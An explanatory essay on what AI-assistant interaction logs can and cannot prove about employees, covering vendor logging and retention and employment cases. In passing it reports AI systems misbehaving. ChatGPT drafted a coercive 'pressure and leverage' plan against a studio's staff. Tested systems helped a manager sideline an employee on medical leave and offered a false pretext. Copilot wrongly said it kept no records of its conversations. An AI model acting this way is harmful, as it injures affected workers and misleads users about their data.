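# Should AI Interaction Logs Be Used to Judge Employees' Character or Conduct?

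## The question and the terms it needs

Many employers now give their staff AI assistants, such as Microsoft's Copilot or a company version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and these products store what people type into them. An interaction log is the stored record of a person's exchanges with an AI system. It contains the prompts, the replies, any files, the times and, where the AI can act on its own, the actions it took. The employer can often read the log when a worker uses a workplace account, meaning one the employer provides and administers. Managers, security teams and sometimes courts then have to decide what the log is evidence of.

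In an invented case, an account manager at a mid-sized supplier asks an AI assistant to merge two spreadsheets. It gets the columns wrong three times, and she swears at it at length. Eleven minutes later, she asks it how to copy the full client list out of the sales database. A few weeks later, someone in IT comes across both prompts and sends them to her manager.

He might conclude that she copied the client list, or tried to. That is a conclusion about conduct, meaning what a worker did. He might conclude that she is hot-tempered and untrustworthy. That is a conclusion about character, meaning the lasting dispositions, such as honesty or cruelty, that are supposed to explain how a person acts across many situations. Or he might conclude that she is likely to leave for a competitor and take the firm's customers with her. That is a conclusion about risk, meaning what a worker may do. In practice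 people mix these conclusions. "She swore at the thing and then went for the client list" sounds like a plain statement of fact, but it includes all three kinds of claim.

### What each conclusion needs

Logs are most useful for judging conduct, but even for that, this one gives the manager only part of the evidence needed. It is decent evidence that someone signed in to her account typed certain words at a certain time. It is not evidence that she copied anything, since she could have asked how to do it without doing it. The database's export records could settle whether a file left the system. The manager would also need to know what she had permission to do (account managers often export client lists for mailings), whether anybody had asked her to do it, and what the firm's rules were.

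An act that nobody disputes may still not be misconduct, as a Beijing case shows. In July 2024 a woman surnamed Wu, who did legal and compliance work for an insurance company, uploaded a table of internal audit findings to an outside AI platform to get help with slides and data analysis. A month later the company dismissed her for a serious breach of its rules, citing the confidentiality agreement she had signed and the risk that the platform would keep the data. Nobody disputed the upload. According to 中国之声's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), a Chinese national radio report, the court considered whether she had meant to break the rules, whether any rule forbade outside AI tools, and whether the upload had done any harm. A company leader had recommended the tool, no rule banned it, and the company could not prove a leak or a loss. The court annulled the dismissal. The company could have lost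 even with a perfect log of the upload, because the log would not have shown intent to break the rules, a rule against the tool, or harm.

Judging character requires a different sort of evidence, and much more of it. A disposition is a pattern, so the manager would want to know how the employee behaves on many days, with people as well as with software, and when nothing has gone wrong. He would also want to know how other workers talk to an assistant after three failures in a row. If half the office swears at it, he learns almost nothing distinctive about her from her swearing. A more basic uncertainty is whether people treat software the way they treat colleagues, which only studies that observe the same people with both can settle.

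A conclusion about risk is a forecast, and one person's log alone cannot support it. The manager would need records of many past workers, showing how often those who asked that kind of question went on to take client data and how often those who never asked did so too. Few firms have such records, but some make the forecasts anyway. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, told the Associated Press that employers can now assemble "dossiers" on workers and use them to punish people or to try to predict what they will do (ABC News, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, 2026). The forecast may take the form of a risk score, a number or flag that estimates how likely a worker is to cause harm. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a UK government consultation on workplace monitoring, treats risk scores as normally informing a human manager's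 decision, but adds that the process can amount to fully automated decision-making if the human oversight is only token.

These conclusions also justify different responses. If the account manager copied the list without permission, the firm may be justified in warning or even dismissing her. If she only might copy it, the firm has grounds for a precaution, such as limiting who can export the database, without believing anything bad about her. It is less clear what a judgement of her character adds. If she copied the list, that is reason enough to act, and if she did not, it is hard to see what punishing her for a bad temper towards software would achieve. Character is probably more relevant to promotion, since a firm has reason to consider the temper of someone who will supervise its trainees, though whether a log can reveal this is a separate question.

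### Permission to read is not proof

Much of the public argument about workplace monitoring is about access, meaning who may look and at what. Anyone on a work-issued machine "should expect that there's some type of monitoring", Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group, told the Associated Press. Even if Tsukayama is right, and the account manager signed a policy letting the firm read every prompt, her manager still does not know whether she copied the list. Permission to read the log does not strengthen what he infers from it, and a manager who reads a log without any right to do so may still find out something true.

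IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026) describes a Dutch consultant whose employer dismissed him on the spot during his sick leave after finding ChatGPT conversations about negotiating severance on his work laptop. The court found his use of the laptop during sick leave blameworthy, but not serious enough for immediate dismissal, and awarded him £6,517.42. A sick employee who fears for his job might ask ChatGPT such questions in good faith, though a suspicious reader could easily decide that he was scheming.

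A looser parallel involves messages between colleagues. After a single report of misuse at its Dundee contact centre, the British telecoms company BT went through three months of messages on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won claims for unfair dismissal, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553, and the judge found that the managers responsible "had approached matters with a completely closed mind", as Illingworth recounts in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (2026). Illingworth wrote at the end of September 2026 that no employer had yet been shown to have disciplined someone over the contents of prompts in a company AI tool. The Dutch case, reported eight weeks later, comes close to being an example.

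### Terms for weighing the evidence

Psychologists who study character mostly measure personality traits, and their standard model is the Big Five: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness (roughly, warmth and cooperativeness) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety, anger and low mood). Each trait is a scale, and a questionnaire places a person on it relative to other people. Someone who says she plans ahead, keeps her files in order and finishes what she starts will score high on conscientiousness. The account manager's outburst could be a sign of low agreeableness or high neuroticism, and one outburst isn't enough to tell which. Her manager is worried about her honesty, which is not one of the five traits.

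A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things move together. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Mac, Yelin and colleagues, in *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, used a survey from 2022 and 2023. Among workers who said their employer tracked their speed, 30% reported fair or poor mental health, compared with 20% of other workers. About 38% of the workers said their employer tracked them, and together these figures give an r of roughly 0.11. A gap between two groups can therefore look large even when the correlation is too weak to predict one worker's mental health well. The correlation also doesn't show that tracking causes poor mental health. Tracking was more common among younger workers, less educated workers and those who got their jobs through an app, and any of these differences might account for part of the gap.

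Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a measure. The same measure can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. For example, a count of prompts is fine for working out server load but may be a poor guide to who works hard. One large medical-device company told about 5,000 employees to send its internal assistant at least 200 queries a month. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that employees' totals bunched at 200 and that 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The company later revised the scheme and cut the target to 100. Query volume fell by 30%, with repeated or off-task queries making up about 90% of the fall, while monthly sales among the sales staff rose by 7%. The counts under the old target were accurate, but a manager who used them to rank people by effort would have been rewarding padding, at least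 in part.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait or has done the act in question. When it is low, even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 10 of a firm's 1,000 employees mean to steal client data, and a filter that scans prompts catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Since 5% of 990 is about 50 people, around 85% of the 59 or so people flagged are false positives, meaning people who do not intend to steal client data.

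When an act is more common, flags from a filter with the same error rates are more likely to be correct. KRDO's *Nearly 2 in 5 US workers have put company information* describes a July 2026 survey of 500 US workers, in which 11.8% said they had entered customer or client information into a personal AI account, one that their employer does not control. At that base rate, the filter would flag about 106 people correctly and 44 wrongly, so most of its flags would now be correct. To judge how likely a flag is to be correct, an employer needs to know both how often the filter errs and how common the act is.

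### What employers and workers have at stake

AI use and digital monitoring are both common at work now. As of August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that roughly 70% of firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia have adopted AI. About one in three UK organisations actively monitor employees' digital activity, according to a 2025 survey of managers cited by the UK government, up from one in five employers in 2023. Other estimates range from 20% to 85%, probably in part because researchers define monitoring differently.

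Employers have serious reasons to look at these logs. For the supplier in the invented case, the client list may be the most valuable thing it owns, and if the account manager really is leaving with it, the supplier needs to find out quickly. Confidentiality is also a wider concern. In the survey that KRDO published, 38% of workers admitted putting at least one type of work information into a personal AI account, and 10.6% had entered employee or HR records, which include information about other workers. The survey's sponsor, Kolmogorov Law, is a business-litigation firm, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Logs can also help with security. The person typing into the account manager's account might be an intruder with a stolen password, and checking the log could clear her. Colleagues' safety can be at risk too. If a worker asks an assistant to find a co-worker's home address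 after a quarrel, few people would want the firm to ignore it. And many firms have legal duties to clients and regulators to investigate when personal data ends up where it shouldn't.

Workers have equally real interests in privacy and fair treatment. Privacy comes first for most people, because they tell an assistant things they would not put in a work email. Illingworth lists health questions, the job someone is applying for and the grievance about a manager. Fair treatment matters at least as much once an employer is considering a decision about a worker. The UK government acknowledges that monitoring systems can produce biased or unfair outcomes, particularly when they rely on incomplete or inaccurate data, and that workers struggle to challenge a decision if they cannot find out how the employer reached it. Many workers do not know what their employer allows or monitors. Only 35.8% of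 the workers in the July survey said that their employer had a clear written policy on what they may share with AI tools. In EisnerAmper's *SURVEY* (2025), which covered US desk workers with degrees who had used AI for work, 22% said that their employer actively monitored that use, though some of the others may have been monitored without knowing it.

The freedom to think aloud is the easiest interest to overlook. People type half-formed things into an assistant, such as a furious email they will never send or a question about a rule they have no intention of breaking. Some don't know what they think until they have typed it. Ragnar Heil, who runs workshops on Copilot, took the title of his essay *Can My Boss See This?* (2026) from a question the people he trains keep asking. He writes that they are rarely trying to hide something dishonest and want to know whether the assistant is a tool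 for them or a window for someone else. The account manager may only have been doing the equivalent of muttering at the screen, but in a form that leaves a record.

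## How a worker's prompts become records an employer can read

Suppose the account manager was signed in to her workplace account when she typed her question about the client list into Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Copilot reads whatever files it needs and answers. Microsoft's systems make two records of the exchange, and an employer can learn different things from each.

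One record of a worker's Copilot use is an entry in the firm's audit log, a list of events in its Microsoft software. If the firm has auditing switched on, these entries appear without further setup. According to Microsoft, an entry gives the user, the time, the app she was working in and any files or emails that Copilot opened to answer her. It also includes an automated flag for any suspected "jailbreak", an attempt to talk the AI out of its restrictions. It does not include what she typed, so someone with only this entry would know that she used Copilot in Excel at 11:03 and which spreadsheet it read, but would have to guess her question. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) explains that staff need one of two audit roles to search these entries. Microsoft keeps them for 180 days unless the firm sets a longer period, according to *Copilot Interaction Audit Logging (Purview Unified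 Audit Log)*, a technical guide that cites Microsoft's documentation.

Microsoft also copies the full text of her prompt and the reply into a hidden folder in her mailbox. Neither she nor an administrator can normally open that folder, but compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery tools, programs for finding electronic records in lawsuits and internal investigations.

The firm decides how long the text lasts by setting a retention policy. In one of Microsoft's examples, the policy is 30 days and a worker deletes her prompt after 10. It disappears from her screen, but compliance staff can still find it until the 30 days are up, and usually for a few days more, because deletion runs in stages. Even if the firm sets the policy to delete everything after one day, the text may take 16 days to go. A legal hold on her mailbox, which preserves records for a dispute, stops permanent deletion.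 If she resigns and the firm deletes her account, any messages under a retention policy stay searchable in an inactive mailbox.

A Microsoft employee posting as davidrobbins (2026) explains in *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* that a keyword search returns only the messages that match, so an investigator may see a worker's question without anything that came before it. A premium option adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after, and another joins the separate messages into a readable transcript. Because copies of the messages are stored in the same mailbox as the worker's email, a broad search about something else, such as a late delivery, can also return them unless the investigator excludes them. Outside eDiscovery, activity explorer, a screen in Microsoft's data-security software, can also display text from prompts and replies.

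### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compare

The other large vendors also give employers access to the text, though only on some plans. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a Compliance Platform in ChatGPT Enterprise that sends conversations to the employer's own legal and security software. Its logs are append-only, so nobody can change an entry later. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, separates events from text, much as Microsoft does. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, an activity feed lists logins, new chats and file uploads without any of the text, which the employer retrieves through a separate channel.

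Google's equivalent is Vault, its tool for keeping and searching company records. In February 2025, Google added the Gemini app to Vault searches, so that authorised staff could find prompts and replies by person and date and export them (Google, 2025). In June 2026 it added retention rules and legal holds, but these do not cover Gemini's writing help inside Gmail or Docs (Google, 2026). The employer's record of the same request can therefore differ depending on whether the worker typed it in the Gemini app or in Gmail or Docs.

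How long the text is kept depends on the vendor and the settings. Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise chats indefinitely unless the firm sets a limit or the worker deletes them, and it keeps the activity feed for six years. The Gemini app saves conversations for 18 months by default, according to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*. An administrator can change that to 3 or 36 months or turn history off, though Google may then still store conversations for up to 72 hours. Google Vault rules override all of these periods and can preserve chats forever. For ChatGPT, workspace administrators choose the period, with a minimum of 90 days, according to OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory. OpenAI's compliance logs go back only 30 days, but a firm can download them continuously and keep the copies under its own policies. A worker may therefore learn little from a vendor's time limit about how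 long her employer will have the text.

In all four products, reading the text requires a permission that a line manager is unlikely to have. Only a workspace owner, not an administrator, can grant access to ChatGPT conversation messages. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the Primary Owner, who has overall control of a Claude Enterprise account, can switch on the channel for retrieving text, and administrators cannot see the settings page. These limits give some protection against idle snooping, but they also mean that the manager who decides what happens to the account manager will often be reading an extract that someone else selected.

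Smaller firms may have less access, depending on the vendor. According to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, colleagues on that plan cannot automatically see one another's chats, and the plan has no data export. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* explains that the Primary Owner of a Claude Team plan can request an export that may include workers' conversations.

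Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. If a worker deletes a Claude Enterprise chat, her employer can still see that it existed and when she deleted it, but the text is gone. If a firm has Vault rules for Gemini, deletion only hides the chat from the worker. Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App* says the same rules apply to temporary chats. Locking a ChatGPT conversation with a PIN does not block authorised compliance access.

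The empty record left by a deleted chat is weak evidence of a cover-up. The University of Nebraska advises its staff to delete a chat as soon as they finish the task if they would not want someone to have long-term access to it. At an employer that gives this advice, the deletion may show only that the worker followed it.

Workers get some warning, but how much depends on the product. When they start using a managed ChatGPT account, they receive a notice, repeated in OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, that their administrator may be able to read, export and keep what they type. Anthropic gives similar information at the same stage. Google warns users of temporary chats that activity "might still be visible" to administrators. Microsoft leaves more of the warning to the employer. According to its *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses*, retention policies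 "operate silently in the background", and its *Separate retention policies for Copilot and AI apps* (2025) recommends but does not require telling users about a change to them.

Workers may not be able to find out whether their chats are recorded by asking the assistant. When Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2024) asked Copilot whether it generated compliance records of its conversations, Copilot said it did not, although Microsoft was keeping them. A newer version may answer correctly. But even a worker who reads every notice will know only that someone may read her chats, not whether anyone does.

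### Personal accounts, work laptops and courts

A personal account keeps a worker's chats out of the employer's administration tools. OpenAI lets people stay signed in to a work account and a personal one at the same time, and switching between them doesn't transfer any chats. But if the account manager opens her personal ChatGPT on a work laptop, the firm may still be able to capture the text as it passes through the browser or the company network. Microsoft lists the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek among the apps whose prompts and replies a firm can retain if it has set up a policy to collect the content. Microsoft charges extra for audit entries from other companies' AI tools, so many firms probably don't have them. Whether a firm may lawfully collect any of this is a separate question.

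An employer with access to the device may need no special software, as in the Dutch severance case.

An employer may also gain control of an account that a worker set up herself with her work email address. If the firm proves to OpenAI that it owns the email domain, the account may become a managed one, and the administrator may gain access to its data, including chats the worker wrote before the change.

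Lawsuits are another way an employer can obtain a worker's prompts. In many legal systems, each side must hand over relevant documents, a process known as discovery. The University of Nebraska warns its staff that this covers AI chats on its own platforms and chats in personal accounts used for university work. A court or the police can also seek chats from the vendor. According to OpenAI's Slack entry, the company removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. An older Mozilla Foundation guide for workers quoted OpenAI as saying that its staff may open business customers' conversations "where required by applicable law". A court order could therefore preserve text that both the worker and her employer thought they had deleted. This process is slow and normally requires a legal dispute or a criminal investigation, so it probably matters little for everyday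 discipline.

### When the software acts as well as answers

The assistant in the invented case only answered a question, but many newer products are agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Their logs mix the worker's requests with steps the agent took that the worker didn't specify.

Suppose the account manager had instead told an agent to get the customer contacts ready for a mailing. The agent could open the sales database, export every client record to her laptop and then pick out the names it needed. The log would contain a full export of the client list in a session under her name, although she never asked for one. To judge her fairly, a manager would have to separate her instruction from the agent's tool calls, the commands it sends to other programs.

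Anthropic's session transcripts make this possible up to a point. They include the worker's prompts, Claude's replies, and the tool calls with their results. They leave out the model's written reasoning, so the manager could see that the agent exported everything but not why. Tool calls and results are cut off after 10,000 bytes, a few pages of text, unless the employer asks for more, and a placeholder replaces each image or PDF. For sessions on a worker's own machine, the transcript covers only what passed between that machine and Anthropic, so it can't show what then happened to the file on her laptop.

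The person named in a session may not have been at the keyboard. Claude can run scheduled tasks in the cloud, and the employer's records show each run as an agent's session under the name of the person who started it. The transcript omits the task's name and schedule. A manager who noticed only the person's name and the time might conclude that they had been working at three in the morning. According to OpenAI, its records for workplace agents can include each agent's schedule and triggers as well as the messages it writes, which should make this mistake easier to avoid.

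Some agent work leaves much less of a record. For agents that a firm builds in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's audit log contains only an identifying number for the conversation, and a separate security tool "attempts to retrieve" the text. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, leaves a transcript when someone signs in with a Claude Enterprise account, but not when they use it through certain outside cloud services. Two programmers at the same firm could therefore do identical work and only one of them would have a transcript. The difference between their logs would reflect how they signed in more than how they behave.

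### What the log leaves out or distorts

Even an ordinary chat log contains words the worker did not write. Copilot offers ready-made prompts, and when someone clicks on one, Microsoft records it as a user prompt. If the account manager pastes in a customer's abusive email and asks for a polite reply, the abuse becomes part of her prompt. Anthropic lets people store reusable sets of instructions as "skills", and in transcripts of sessions on a worker's machine, text from a skill can look the same as text the user typed. Someone reading the transcript might read a blunt instruction in a skill, perhaps one a colleague wrote, as a sign of the worker's mood that day.

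Colleagues and automatic triggers can also add text to a worker's account. On ChatGPT Business, a teammate can share a scheduled task with her, which gives her a separate copy containing the teammate's instructions. Other tasks start automatically when something happens in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, where programmers store code. If she continues a conversation that a colleague shared, OpenAI creates a new private conversation in her workspace, which presumably still contains the colleague's earlier prompts.

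Copilot also keeps "memories", notes about a worker that it uses in her later chats. Some record things she asked it to remember, and others are details it inferred from her chat history, according to Microsoft's *Retention for Copilot Memory* (2026). Compliance staff can retrieve these notes, which remain even if the conversation they came from is deleted. An investigator could find a note that she is looking for a new job, with no surviving chat to show whether she said so or Copilot inferred it from, say, her helping her brother with his CV.

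It can also be hard to tell who was typing. Several people may share one login, or someone may use an unlocked computer. According to an undated Microsoft training page, Copilot's audit details do not identify the device, which removes one obvious way of checking. The records can also be incomplete. The same page says that auditing does not work for Copilot in Teams when meeting transcripts are off. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* recounts that Copilot's audit records used to omit some of the files it had read, until a complaint led Microsoft to fix the problem. An audit entry from that period that lists no files is therefore poor evidence that Copilot opened none.

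The largest gap is everything that happened away from the assistant. A log does not contain the phone call before the prompt, the remark across the desk or the joke that a colleague was watching her type. Losing a single turn can have the same effect. Here is an invented log of the account manager's morning, with the results of a search for swear words and the phrase "client list":

| Time | What she typed | Does the search find it? |
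|---|---|---|
| 10:52 | A string of insults, after the third bad merge of the spreadsheets | Yes |
| 10:58 | A pasted message from the marketing team, who need contact details for everyone the firm sells to by noon, for a letter about new prices | No |
| 11:03 | A question about how to copy the full client list out of the sales database | Yes |
| 11:20 | A request to shorten the letter about new prices | No |

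The search finds only the entries at 10:52 and 11:03, which together suggest that an angry employee is taking the firm's customers for herself. The missing 10:58 entry shows that she is doing a task for marketing and is annoyed with a spreadsheet. A missing entry can also make someone look better than she should. If she had written at 10:58 that she was starting at a competitor on Monday, the other two entries would understate the case against her.

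Copilot's optional setting would bring back the 10:58 entry. Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app* explains that Vault does something similar with every search export, adding the prompts and replies from 12 hours before and after each match. It adds them only from the same conversation, so the export could still leave out marketing's message if she had pasted it into a separate chat. If marketing had made the request by phone, no setting would recover it, and her manager would have to ask her or the marketing team.

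## Using logs to establish what a worker did

A worker who pastes a confidential report into an AI tool that her employer has not approved discloses the report by sending the prompt, so a log of that prompt is very direct evidence of what she did. If she only asks how someone might leak such a report, the log records only her question, and her employer still has to find out what she meant by it and whether she did anything.

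### When typing the prompt is the act

Workers in a dispute with their employer have a reason to upload documents to a chatbot. *Hasta la vista, confidentiality* (Silvapulle, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian computing academic who gave his emails, conversations and meeting records to ChatGPT to help him run a claim against Macquarie University. He told the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, that he had done this, and he won his claim.

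Other uploads could end in dismissal. Silvapulle and colleagues, writing for the law firm Clayton Utz, distinguish asking an AI tool about the principles of unfair dismissal from giving it the documents from a dismissal, which may include colleagues' medical details or witness statements. They say the seriousness of an upload depends on how much the worker disclosed and how sensitive it was, whether she knew the rules and broke them deliberately, whether she had permission to use that tool, and what risk she created. A log can show how much she disclosed and how sensitive it was if it includes the file. It is unlikely to show whether anyone had trained her, or whether the firm had left the tool available on its laptops, which might have given her good reason to think she could use it. The Beijing insurer lost its case even though nobody disputed the upload, partly because a company leader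 had recommended the tool.

Harassing material is less straightforward. If a worker asks an assistant for ten insults about a colleague's weight and posts them in the team chat, the log helps to prove where they came from. If he never shows them to anyone, he may have broken a rule about company software, but his colleague has received no abuse. A fake sexual image of the colleague is a harder case, because many people would say that making it wrongs her even if nobody else sees it.

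Some prompts directly influence decisions about other people. Ogletree Deakins, a US employment law firm, gives the example of a recruiter who told an AI system to rank candidates and prioritise anyone with a Christian background. If the recruiter used that ranking, the prompt was part of the discrimination.

What a worker does with a draft he asked for usually matters more than the prompt. The Fair Work Commission dealt with such a case after Fujifilm Data Management Solutions dismissed Marcus Wibmer, a Sydney software developer who had worked there for more than ten years. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the dispute began when a colleague said that Wibmer's work had "caused more pain than gain". Wibmer replied "far q", which he later called a typo for "far out". He asked for an apology but refused the one the colleague offered. He then sent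 managers a series of long emails, which came to cover the dress code, sexual harassment and whistleblower protection.

Wibmer did not deny that AI had drafted the emails, but said he had reviewed and edited them, and he accepted responsibility for them. Deputy President Tony Slevin of the Commission found them "needlessly detailed" and "combative and demanding", and upheld the dismissal. The Commission's Full Bench refused permission to appeal, according to FairWork Mate's summary of its decision, *the Applicant v Fujifilm Data Management Solutions Pty Ltd*. Slevin did not need the prompts to uphold the dismissal, because the managers already had the emails. If Wibmer had generated the same drafts but never sent them, the log might have looked almost identical, even though his managers would have had nothing to complain about.

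### One question and five explanations

Suppose that, a week after her letter about new prices, the account manager asks her workplace assistant, "How could someone take our client list when they leave without IT noticing?" Her earlier question about copying the list turned out to be for the marketing team. This question sounds worse, and she pasted no message with it that would explain why she asked.

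She may be planning to take the list. She may also have heard at lunch that a salesman at another firm had been caught doing it, and wondered how. She could be testing whether the assistant would answer, or whether the firm's controls have a hole in them. She could be writing a crime story in her break. Or somebody may have asked her to write a warning for new staff about data theft, and she wanted to know what to warn them about. Each explanation implies that other evidence should exist:

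| Explanation | What else would probably exist | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An export of the list, files on a personal drive, a job offer from a competitor | No export, and no further interest in the subject |
| Curiosity | A news story or office conversation from about that time | A run of increasingly specific questions about the firm's own systems |
| Testing | A message to IT about what she found | She told nobody, before or afterwards |
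| Fiction | Characters, scenes or earlier chapters | Exact details of the firm's software and nothing resembling a story |
| Drafting a warning | A request from a manager, or a draft addressed to colleagues | No draft, and nobody who remembers asking for one |

Most of this evidence is outside the log, and what is inside it can mislead. People sometimes tell an assistant that a question is for a novel because they expect it to refuse otherwise, so the words "for a story" are weak evidence without the story itself. More than one explanation can also be true, since a person who starts out curious may end up making a plan.

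A suspicious manager will probably ask whether a thief would type such a thing. A thief might, but the manager also needs to ask how often people who are not thieves type it. Take again the invented firm in which 10 of 1,000 employees mean to steal client data. Suppose that two of those ten ask an assistant how to do it unnoticed, and that one in every hundred of the other 990 employees asks the same thing for other reasons. Then two planners and about ten others have asked, so roughly one in six of the people who ask is planning a theft.

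The question is still evidence. Someone planning a theft is 20 times as likely to ask it as anyone else (20% against 1%), so it raises the chance that the account manager is planning one from 1% to about 17%. That easily justifies checking the export records, which takes a few minutes, but not firing her. Nobody knows the true rates. If the firm had just run a training session on data theft, many more innocent people might ask, and the question would be weaker evidence.

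Questions like this can be used against either side of a workplace dispute. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026) considers an employee who asks ChatGPT how to bring a retaliation claim against her employer. The employer's lawyers might argue that she was inventing the claim. It also considers a manager who asks how to dismiss a pregnant employee without getting sued. The employee's lawyers might argue that pregnancy was the real reason, even if the manager had legitimate grounds. Both arguments are weak if the question is the only evidence. Someone whose employer really had retaliated against her would need to know how to bring a claim, and a cautious manager with legitimate grounds would also want to avoid a lawsuit.

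The rest of the conversation can change what a question seems to mean. Lauren Hicks of Ogletree Deakins and her colleagues tested at least six AI systems with a prompt from an imaginary manager who wanted to keep an employee off an important project because she took a lot of medical leave. Some systems warned of the legal risk and then helped anyway. One suggestion was to give operational costs as the reason, which Hicks had not mentioned. A log of that chat would contain a discriminatory motive and a false excuse, but only the motive came from the manager. An investigator would have to look at what he typed next and what he told the employee to find out whether he adopted the excuse.

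Hicks also omitted the medical leave from the first prompt and mentioned it later. The systems gave advice freely at the start and often did not take it back. Someone who read only the first exchange would see an ordinary question about staffing.

### How courts have used AI chats

A review published by the University of Salford of more than 2,000 UK employment tribunal cases involving WhatsApp since 2019 found that tribunals treat these informal messages like any other document. Courts seem to be treating AI chats in much the same way.

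The most damaging chats so far are those of a chief executive in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, which a Delaware court decided in March 2026. Krafton, a games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million and owed up to $250 million more if the studio met certain conditions. Ogletree Deakins (2026) recounts that Krafton's chief executive thought paying the extra money would make him look like "a pushover". His head of corporate development warned him that dismissing people without cause would not remove the debt and could lead to a lawsuit. The chief executive turned to ChatGPT instead, and it produced a strategy with a "pressure and leverage package".

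Krafton then did much of what ChatGPT had suggested. It posted a message on the studio's website without the studio's knowledge and locked the studio out of its own publishing platform. On July 1, 2025, it dismissed three key employees, supposedly over the premature release of a game, a reason it abandoned at trial. The court found that the stated reason for each dismissal was a pretext. The court reinstated the head of the studio and extended the deadline for earning the extra payment.

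The chats were strong evidence of the chief executive's intent because so much other evidence supported them. A colleague had warned him plainly, he had gone ahead anyway, and Krafton's actions followed the plan. If he had asked ChatGPT the same questions and then paid the money, a court would have had little reason to consider the chats.

He also admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. The Ogletree lawyers point out that this may amount to spoliation, the destruction of evidence that a party should have kept. A worker who clears her chats every Friday on her employer's advice is in a very different position from an executive who deletes particular conversations about a deal he is trying to get out of.

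Two American rulings from February 2026 addressed whether the other side in a case can see a person's AI chats, without having to decide what the chats prove about the person who typed them. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman without a lawyer was suing her former employer for discrimination, and the company wanted her ChatGPT prompts. According to Fisher Phillips' *Can Your AI Chat History Be Used Against You in a Lawsuit?*, a federal court in Michigan refused the request. It held that the prompts were irrelevant and that, in any event, the rule protecting material prepared for litigation covered them. A week later, in *United States v. Heppner*, a New York federal court gave no protection to a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude. His lawyer had not directed him to have them, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share them with third parties, including regulators.

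A London case is more useful on that point, although it involved a witness statement and not a chat log. Illingworth recounts that Miss E Kaloudi Tsikni, whose first language is Greek, used ChatGPT to write her statement for a sexual harassment claim. After the tribunal upheld six of her seven allegations, the people she had sued asked it to reconsider, partly because of the AI. Judge Khan refused in the Employment Tribunal's *Miss E Kaloudi Tsikni v 1. Mr M Kontis 2. Alphakon Limited*. The tribunal had known about the AI and taken it into account when weighing her evidence. When there was doubt about whose words were in the statement, it had also recalled her to describe the harassment aloud in Greek, through an interpreter, so that the other side could test her account.

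### What BT did with three months of messages

The Employment Tribunal's *Mr K Khokhar and Ms L Miller v British Telecommunications plc* (2026) shows how an employer can go wrong with stored messages. In that case, one report of misuse led to a review of three months of Teams messages. Kasam Khokhar and Lynsey Miller worked remotely for BT's Dundee contact centre. According to PJH Law's *In Khokhar & Miller v British Telecommunications Plc*, a colleague had posted an angry message about someone else at work. Taken literally, the message implied violence. Khokhar and Miller replied in support.

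BT took the words literally. According to HR Grapevine's *BT duo accused of 'inciting violence' against colleague in Teams chat* (2026), BT alleged that the messages "could be deemed as inciting violence" and, for one of the pair, "inciting violence and hate". It dismissed both for gross misconduct, the most serious category, which allows dismissal without notice.

The tribunal found both dismissals unfair. It held that the managers had closed minds and that BT could reasonably have investigated more widely and considered lesser penalties. It also criticised BT for ignoring context and workplace culture, according to Excello Law's *When is an employer justified in dismissing an employee?*. *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks* (Vioque, 2026) reports that BT had not trained the two employees to use the platform properly.

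The Employment Tribunal's *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc* describes in more detail what seems to have been the same review. BT's investigators searched Teams messages from October 1, 2024 to January 9, 2025 for language that looked worrying. They interviewed none of the people involved. BT then dismissed 12 people at the contact centre, including Jack Caird, a customer service adviser who had been there for five years.

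The investigators had found three of Caird's exchanges. In one, he had added "arab bastard" to the birthday greetings for a colleague. People in Dundee call supporters of the football club Dundee United "the Arabs", and Caird, who supported the rival club, was teasing a United fan. The manager who heard the case, Michael Aitken, already knew the nickname and dropped the charge.

In another exchange, Caird shared an email about Islamophobia Awareness Month, remarked that it lasted a full month and added "cos thats what this nation needs right now". A colleague replied "wanna bomb it". Caird told Aitken that he had been questioning the campaign's length. In the third exchange, Caird mentioned visiting Auschwitz on a trip to Poland, and a colleague made a tasteless joke about it.

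Aitken dismissed him, and a second manager, Jeremy Smitham, rejected his appeal. Both refused to believe that he had been talking about the length of the campaign. Neither could explain why they had disregarded his remark about the full month, which came just before the comment they objected to and supported his account. The remark was in the investigators' own report, but Smitham seemed surprised when someone pointed it out to him at the tribunal.

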